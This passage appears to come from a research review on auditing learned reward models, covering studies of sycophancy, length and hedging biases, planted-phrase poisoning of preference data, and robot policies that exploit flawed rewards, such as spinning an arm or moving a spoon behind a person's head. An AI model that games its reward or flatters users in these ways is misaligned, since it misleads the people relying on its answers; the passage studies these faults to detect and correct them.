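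- *SparseRM* (2025) selects features of a language model that separate preferred from rejected answers and fits a small reward model to them.

For a dataset about truthful answers, the ten most prominent features that *SparseRM* found included ones labelled "WRONG, untrue remarks" and "Joking, kidding, pranks, fooling". The paper takes these as evidence that the model judges whether statements are correct. But a reward that relied on the joking feature could miss a false statement made in a serious tone. Like a saliency map, the labels suggest a hypothesis, which one could test by rewriting answers to change their tone but not their facts.

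Nadaf's experiments show why such tests are necessary. He divided the scores of two reward models among the 64 components of each network, using the same weighted sum. He then replaced each component's activity on one answer with its activity on another and measured how much the score changed. The two measures of importance disagreed, with an average rank correlation of −0.26 for one model and −0.03 for the other. In one comparison, the last layer's feed-forward block contributed most to the score directly, at 5.6 points, but replacing the activity of the first layer's block had the largest effect, at 30.3.

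Some disagreement is expected, because a change in the first layer affects every later layer, while the weighted sum includes only what a component adds directly. The experiment also used only one pair of answers for each of three topics. Still, it shows that a large contribution to the score does not prove a large causal effect.

Nadaf also added directions for six concepts to the hidden state of one of the models. "Confidence" and "hedging" raised the score by similar amounts, 0.77 and 0.71 per unit, although they are nearly opposites. These two directions probably have something else in common, so their names may be misleading.

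### Rewards with readable weights

Instead of interpreting a reward network after training, developers can build a reward from parts that people already understand. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, use a rubric, a list of behaviours that a language model scores separately. The reward is a weighted sum of these scores:

$$R(x,y)=\sum_k w_k\,s_k(x,y)$$

Gaebler and colleagues took the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its model Claude, a long statement of how Claude should behave, and turned it into 329 items. They used 89 of these in their experiments, mostly ones whose scores varied enough between answers to estimate a weight. Three language models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, each scored answers on these 89 items and ranked the answers according to the constitution. Gaebler and colleagues then fitted a set of weights to each model's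 rankings.

One item measures sycophancy, which here means changing an assessment to match the user's opinion. A grader can't recognise this from a single answer, since the model might have given the same assessment anyway, so it compares the answer with new answers to the same prompt without the user's opinion. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the item's fitted weight was positive for Gemma, near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. The reward fitted to Gemma's rankings therefore favoured sycophancy, and the weight showed this before any policy was trained on that reward.

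The weight was also easy to correct. Gaebler and colleagues changed it to a penalty, used the new reward to pick the best of several answers to each prompt, and fine-tuned the models on those answers. They then asked the models to rate the same text after a user had said they liked or disliked it. The gap between the two ratings shrank substantially for all three models, including on a type of text left out of training. Another safeguard is to fix the sign of most weights in advance, so that the rankings determine how much a behaviour matters but not whether it is good or bad.

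A rubric also limits what the reward can learn from biased data. Its discrimination item records whether an answer treats people differently by gender, but not which gender it favours, so no weight on that item can directly reward stereotypes. When Gaebler and colleagues added gender bias to the preference data for job recommendations, policies trained with ordinary reward networks learned much of the bias, while policies trained with the rubric hardly changed.

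The weights are harder to interpret than they look, however, because many rubric items overlap and each weight in the sum depends on which other items are present. Gemma's positive weight on sycophancy could mean that its rankings favoured sycophancy itself, or something that accompanies it, such as warmth, that the other items failed to capture. The scores $s_k$ also come from a language model, so an auditor has to check the grader as well as the weights, for instance with rewritten answers.

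Gaebler and colleagues recognise that training could exploit any behaviour the rubric omits. Their experiments do little to test this weakness, because they only selected from a fixed set of answers. They did not test the rubric in reinforcement learning, where the policy would be trained to generate new answers that score higher.

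## How often do audits find that a reward depends on spurious features?

Audits of learned rewards regularly find spurious features, but their percentages measure different things. Three rates are easy to confuse:

- The *dependence rate* is the share of audited rewards that detectably depend on a spurious feature.
- The *reversal rate* is the share of judgments that the feature turns from right to wrong.
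- The *harm rate* is the share of cases in which a policy trained on the reward behaves worse.

Suppose a reward model adds 0.1 to the score of any answer that contains a list. An auditor with enough pairs of answers can detect this, so the model counts towards the dependence rate however small the bonus is. The bonus reverses a judgment only when the better answer was ahead by less than 0.1, perhaps in 2% of pairs. But a policy can collect the bonus on every answer by always writing lists, so the harm could be much greater than you would expect from 2% of pairs, or it could be zero if lists suit the questions.

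Small samples are another problem. Michaud and colleagues found a shortcut in two of the three networks in their main text, the ones for the gridworld and Seaquest.

### Control tasks with a known reward

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, measured harm in simulated tasks where they knew the true reward. One was Reacher, the robot-arm task that Wulfe and colleagues adapted to test DARD. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. They collected trajectories from an expert policy that acted at random between 0% and 100% of the time, and ranked pairs of them by true reward. They then fitted a reward network to these comparisons and trained policies on it.

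The network's input included *distractor features*, which don't affect the true reward. In Reacher, the true reward depends only on the tip's distance from the target and the size of the action, but the network also received the joint angles, the joint speeds and the target's coordinates. In Feeding, the distractors included the robot's joint angles and the position of the person's head.

The table shows the results with 52,326 training comparisons. The accuracy figures come from 1,770 comparisons of trajectories that the network had not seen, and the success rates are averages over three training runs.

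| Task | Pairs ranked correctly | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Training on the learned reward produced a worse policy than training on the true reward in all three tasks that have a success measure. The same happened in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing task without one, where the policy trained on the learned reward had a true return of −747, against 179 for the policy trained on the true reward. In all four tasks, the policy trained on the learned reward scored higher under that reward than the policy trained on the true reward did, which rules out failed policy training as the cause of the poor results.

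In Reacher, the policy folded the arm and spun it far faster than in any training example. Joint speed had a slight positive correlation with true reward in the training data, so the network had learned to give a small bonus for speed. In Feeding, the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. Nearly all the training trajectories approached from the front, so the network had learned to give more reward as the signed difference between spoon and mouth positions fell, and that difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth.

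Removing the distractors greatly improved the Reacher policy but did not help in Feeding. The network incorrectly used the signed difference, a feature the true reward depends on. An auditor who only checked whether the reward ignored irrelevant inputs would have missed this fault.

More data helped less than one would expect from the accuracy figures. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 6% to 60% in Feeding, from 4% to 10% in Reacher and from 0% to 1% in Itch Scratching. In Reacher, accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.6% while the policy's true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7.

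HalfCheetah, a running robot, was a partial exception. Its true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network received as an input. With 780 comparisons, the learned reward scored the worse policy higher, but with 52,326 it scored the better one higher. The policy trained on that reward still succeeded only 33% of the time, compared with 86% for the policy trained on the true reward, and Tien and colleagues attribute this to policy training. Across all five tasks and three dataset sizes, the learned reward produced a worse policy than the true reward in all 15 cases, but it scored the worse policy clearly higher in only 13.

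They also tested whether EPIC would reveal the harm. In Feeding, they trained one reward on error-free comparisons and another on comparisons from a simulated person who sometimes made mistakes. On transitions from the reward's training data, the second reward was closer to the true one, with an EPIC distance of 0.136 against 0.165 for the first. On transitions from policy training, the second was further away, at 0.164 against 0.130. The mistakes made policies worse, so an auditor who used only transitions from the reward's training data would have chosen the wrong reward.

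These harm rates do not show how often control tasks go wrong in general, because Tien and colleagues chose benchmark tasks that exhibit the failure. Even for one task, the result depends on the set-up. In a separate Feeding experiment, a policy trained with a reward network that could observe everything relevant succeeded 97% of the time, instead of 60%. When the network could not observe the food, success fell to 4%.

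### Five biases in five language reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent audit for language models. It covers five reward models: three from the Skywork family, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older one built on the language model DeBERTa. The newer models were at or near the top of a public leaderboard.

The test for sycophancy added a suggested answer to the user's question and checked whether the reward model scored that answer highest. It used only questions that the model got right without a suggestion, so a perfect reward model would score a wrong suggestion highest 0% of the time and a right one 100% of the time.

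| Reward model | Backs a wrong suggestion | Backs a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 24% | 96% |

All five models showed the dependence, and the middle column gives each model's reversal rate. The newer models all had lower rates than DeBERTa, though one was only slightly lower. DeBERTa also rejected the right answer 40% of the time when the user had suggested it, so any added text seems to disturb its scores, and part of its 63% reversal rate may be instability rather than deference. The Allen Institute model almost never rejected a right answer that the user had suggested, so its 58% is clearer evidence of deference.

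For the length test, Fein and colleagues paired a wrong answer to a school maths problem with a right one of about the same length, and then with a padded version of the right one that was almost three times as long. If length didn't matter, a model would pick the right answer equally often in both cases. All five models failed, but in different directions. DeBERTa did better when the right answer was padded, while several newer models did worse and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long right one. Testing only for a preference for long answers would have missed the newer models' bias. Their developers had trained them on data curated to remove that preference, and apparently overcorrected.

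The other three tests gave these results:

- **Hedging.** When the right answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. All five models also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with a hedge.
- **Position.** Moving the right answer among the options changed the results by between 2% and 28%, depending on the model and position.
- **Style.** Scores correlated with how typical the text was of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, but every reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4.

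All five rewards thus failed the tests for all five biases, but partly because the samples were large. The style test used 4,800 answers, enough to make any correlation above about 0.03 statistically significant. Hardly any reward has exactly zero correlation with a given feature, so with enough data almost every reward would fail. Effect sizes are more informative. A correlation of 0.1 accounts for only 1% of the variation in the scores' ranks, whereas in the sycophancy test the rewards reversed between a quarter and two thirds of their correct judgments.

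Fein and colleagues did not train policies on these rewards, but they measured a related kind of harm by using each reward model to choose the best of 64 answers to maths problems. They then corrected for length by removing from the hidden state the direction that separates long answers from short ones. The average correlation between score and length among answers to the same problem fell in magnitude from 0.076 to 0.007, but the share of correct choices rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. So a bias that was significant in all five models had lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The bias could still do more damage in policy training, because a policy can write answers longer than any of the 64.

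### How often do reward models disagree with people?

A bias test needs a standard for what the reward should prefer. In school maths the standard is correctness, but for most prompts it has to be human judgment. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used the double-rewrite method of Reber and colleagues to make pairs of answers in which one had more of a given feature. It made 100 pairs for each of five features: length, lists, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. Three people judged every pair, and the researchers compared the majority verdict with the preferences of four reward models, all trained on the same data.

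The reward models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs on average. Excluding ties and split votes left 85 to 98 usable pairs per feature. The 39.4% isn't quite a reversal rate, because the models would also disagree with the majority on some ordinary pairs.

The results for lists show why the reward models' choices need to be compared with people's. Models and people chose the version with a list about equally often, and disagreement was only 12.6%, the lowest of any feature. Judged only by the models' rate of 89.5%, lists would look like the worst bias of the five. The models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people chose it only 33.7% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%, and the models disagreed with the majority on more than half of the pairs.

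The disagreement rate is less reliable when people also disagree with one another. Bharadwaj and colleagues score agreement as 1 when all three annotators agree and 2/3 when only two do. Annotators choosing at random would average 0.75, since all three would agree a quarter of the time. The averages were 0.72 for length and 0.74 for sycophancy. For sycophancy, people also chose each version about equally often, so the majority verdicts may be close to random. Any model would disagree with random verdicts half of the time, so the measured disagreement of 40.6% is weak evidence of a fault. For length, people tended to prefer the shorter version overall, so comparing 60.1% with 33.7% is safer than comparing verdicts pair by pair.

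The evidence is stronger for vagueness, because annotators agreed with each other more often (0.86) and the models still disagreed with them on over half of the pairs. However, the researchers judged these pairs themselves because the questions needed expert knowledge.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also searched 2,500 examples of the reward models' training data for the source of the biases. When only one of two answers was a list, people had preferred it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had preferred it just 54.4% of the time. The trained models relied on the features more than people did. Across the five features, the average correlation with preference was +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people.

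### Planted faults

An auditor who finds no fault in a real reward model can't tell whether the model is sound or the test is weak. Planting a known fault in the training data is one way to find out. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to part of a preference dataset and trained reward models on it. They measured accuracy on an ordinary test set and on one where the phrase appeared in the worse answers. In the control condition, the phrase was equally common in better and worse training answers.

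| Share of data with the phrase | Phrase in the better answer | Accuracy, ordinary test | Accuracy, phrase in worse answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% of the time | 85.2% | 83.1% |
| 20% | 50% (control) | 85.7% | 84.9% |
| 40% | 70% of the time | 84.4% | 82.6% |
| 40% | 50% (control) | 87.0% | 84.8% |
| 80% | 70% of the time | 86.4% | 79.7% |
| 80% | 50% (control) | 86.3% | 85.3% |

Only the last planted fault is easy to see, because accuracy fell by 6.7 percentage points. When the phrase was in 20% or 40% of the data, accuracy fell by about 2 points, but it also fell by 2.2 points in one of the controls. From these results, an auditor could not reliably tell those two faulty models from the controls, even knowing which phrase to test.

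In another experiment, far fewer planted examples had a much larger effect. Li and colleagues took about 71,600 ordinary pairs and added pairs in which the two answers were identical except that the preferred one was in bold or formatted as a list. The bold pairs made up 0.7% of the data and the list pairs 1.4%. The trained model then preferred bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5%, compared with 49.0% and 52.5% without the planted pairs.

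The Bradley-Terry model may explain why the effects differ so much. If a phrase is in the better answer 70% of the time and is independent of everything else, the best-fitting bonus for it is $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, about 0.85. This bonus reverses a judgment only when the better answer would otherwise lead by less than 0.85. In the bold pairs, the formatted answer always wins and nothing else differs, so training can always improve the fit by making the bonus larger. The share of contaminated data therefore does not reliably predict the size of the fault.

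In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) planted the same phrase in question-and-answer data so that it usually marked the better answer. They varied how often it did so in the test data. At worst, an ordinary reward model was right 47% of the time, about the same as random scores (49%). In a second test, they filtered shoe reviews so that positive ones mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. When they weakened and then reversed this link, accuracy fell as low as 31%. Accuracy that far below chance is strong evidence that the model was following the cue. Both experiments used small networks on top of BERT, an older language model, so the figures may not carry over to current reward models.

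In all these experiments, the researchers knew the fault and built the test around it, so the results show how sensitive a test is when it targets a known fault, not how often an auditor would think of the right test. Attempts to remove biases have the same problem. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* that several debiasing methods require developers to name the spurious feature in advance, and that it is hard to anticipate every way a policy could exploit a reward. A better way to measure detection would be to hide a fault from auditors and count how many find it.

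### Correcting one bias can strengthen the effect of another

Even when an auditor finds a bias and a developer removes it, the trained policy may get worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, describe how a correction can redirect a policy from one spurious feature to another. Suppose the true reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the learned reward also adds 2 for length and 1.5 for a confident tone. A policy can choose between three answers:

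| Answer | True reward | Learned reward | After removing the length bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, cautious, right | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Short, cautious, right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Short, confident, wrong | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Before the correction, the long right answer scores highest. Afterwards, the two right answers score the same, so the reward passes a test for length bias, but the confident wrong answer now scores highest. If the starting model gives all three answers equal probability and $\beta=1$ in the formula for the best policy, the correction raises the share of wrong answers from 16% to 45%.

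The reward gave a bonus of 1.5 for confidence both before and after the correction, so the correction did not add a new bias. Before the correction, the length bonus outweighed the confidence bonus. A test for confidence would give the same result both times, even though the confidence bonus now does much more harm.

Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that no evaluation using a fixed set of audit answers, even one that includes the true reward of each answer, can always distinguish a successful correction from one that overcorrects or shifts the policy to another bias. All three can give identical results on the audit answers and differ only on the answers the trained policy later writes. Evaluating the policy's own answers and tracking several features at once can distinguish them. They recommend testing a correction with at least two policies and reporting changes in length, confidence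 and sycophancy as well as correctness.

The main experiment compared two training runs of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on one of the Skywork reward models, one with a length penalty and one without. The penalty shortened the answers as intended. It also made the model express more confidence and lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, but did not change its accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy did not change from their starting levels, so the penalty caused the changes.

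It is less certain that the penalty on words removed hedges and reasoning by redirecting the policy towards a confidence bonus. Hedges and reasoning take up words, so the penalty could have removed them directly. Either way, a check on length alone would have recorded a success.

The side effects also vary. Li and colleagues trained a larger Llama model with a different length penalty. Accuracy fell from the baseline's 83.9% to 76.0% on school maths and from 72.3% to 65.1% on MMLU, but rose from 32.6% to 47.2% on TriviaQA. With another starting model, the same penalty slightly raised average accuracy over nine tests. It is therefore unsafe to assume that a correction affects only its target, though these results don't show how often substitution happens.

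Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases and found that none reported the evidence needed to confirm that the correction had worked, though some or all of them may have.

### Is there a representative estimate?

None of these studies drew its reward models at random from a defined population, so none gives a representative estimate of how common spurious dependence is. Even if the five models in *One Bias After Another* had been a random sample, a result of five out of five would be compatible with a true share as low as 55%. Three of those five came from the same training pipeline, and the four reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* all learned from the same dataset. A fault in the shared data could appear in every model, so the effective sample sizes are smaller than the number of models. Researchers have compared larger sets, such as the 17 models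 in *Poolwise*, but for other purposes.

Auditors test for length and sycophancy because earlier work found problems there, so the rates for these features are probably higher than for a feature picked at random. But audits miss faults that no one thought to test for, so the share of rewards with at least one fault could be higher than any audit reports. The reversal rates also depend on how hard the test is. Rewriting an answer to exaggerate its jargon, or adding a wrong suggestion to every question, shows how a model responds to that feature but not how often such cases arise in use.

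Selective publication probably inflates the reported rates. A paper that reports a new bias, or a method for removing one, needs examples of the bias. A team that tests a reward model and finds no bias has less reason to publish, and a developer who audits a reward privately may never release the result. None of the studies measures the size of this effect.

Some apparent faults may also be legitimate preferences. Li and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on data in which the preferred answers were shorter on average, yet its scores still correlated with length (0.533) on a separate benchmark. They think the model learned a spurious rule that longer is better, which is plausible given the training data. But a longer answer can also be more complete, and their best method for removing the bias lowered the correlation only to 0.468. If every correlation with length counted as a fault,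 the dependence rate would be close to 100% and would do little to show which rewards are safe to use. The maths test avoids this problem by comparing right answers with wrong ones, but it applies only where correctness is easy to check.

A representative estimate would need a defined population, such as all reward models downloaded more than a certain number of times in a year. Before testing, researchers would have to choose which features to test and the smallest effect to count, and they would have to publish the results for every model. To estimate harm as well, they would need to train policies on at least a sample of the rewards, including some that passed the audit.
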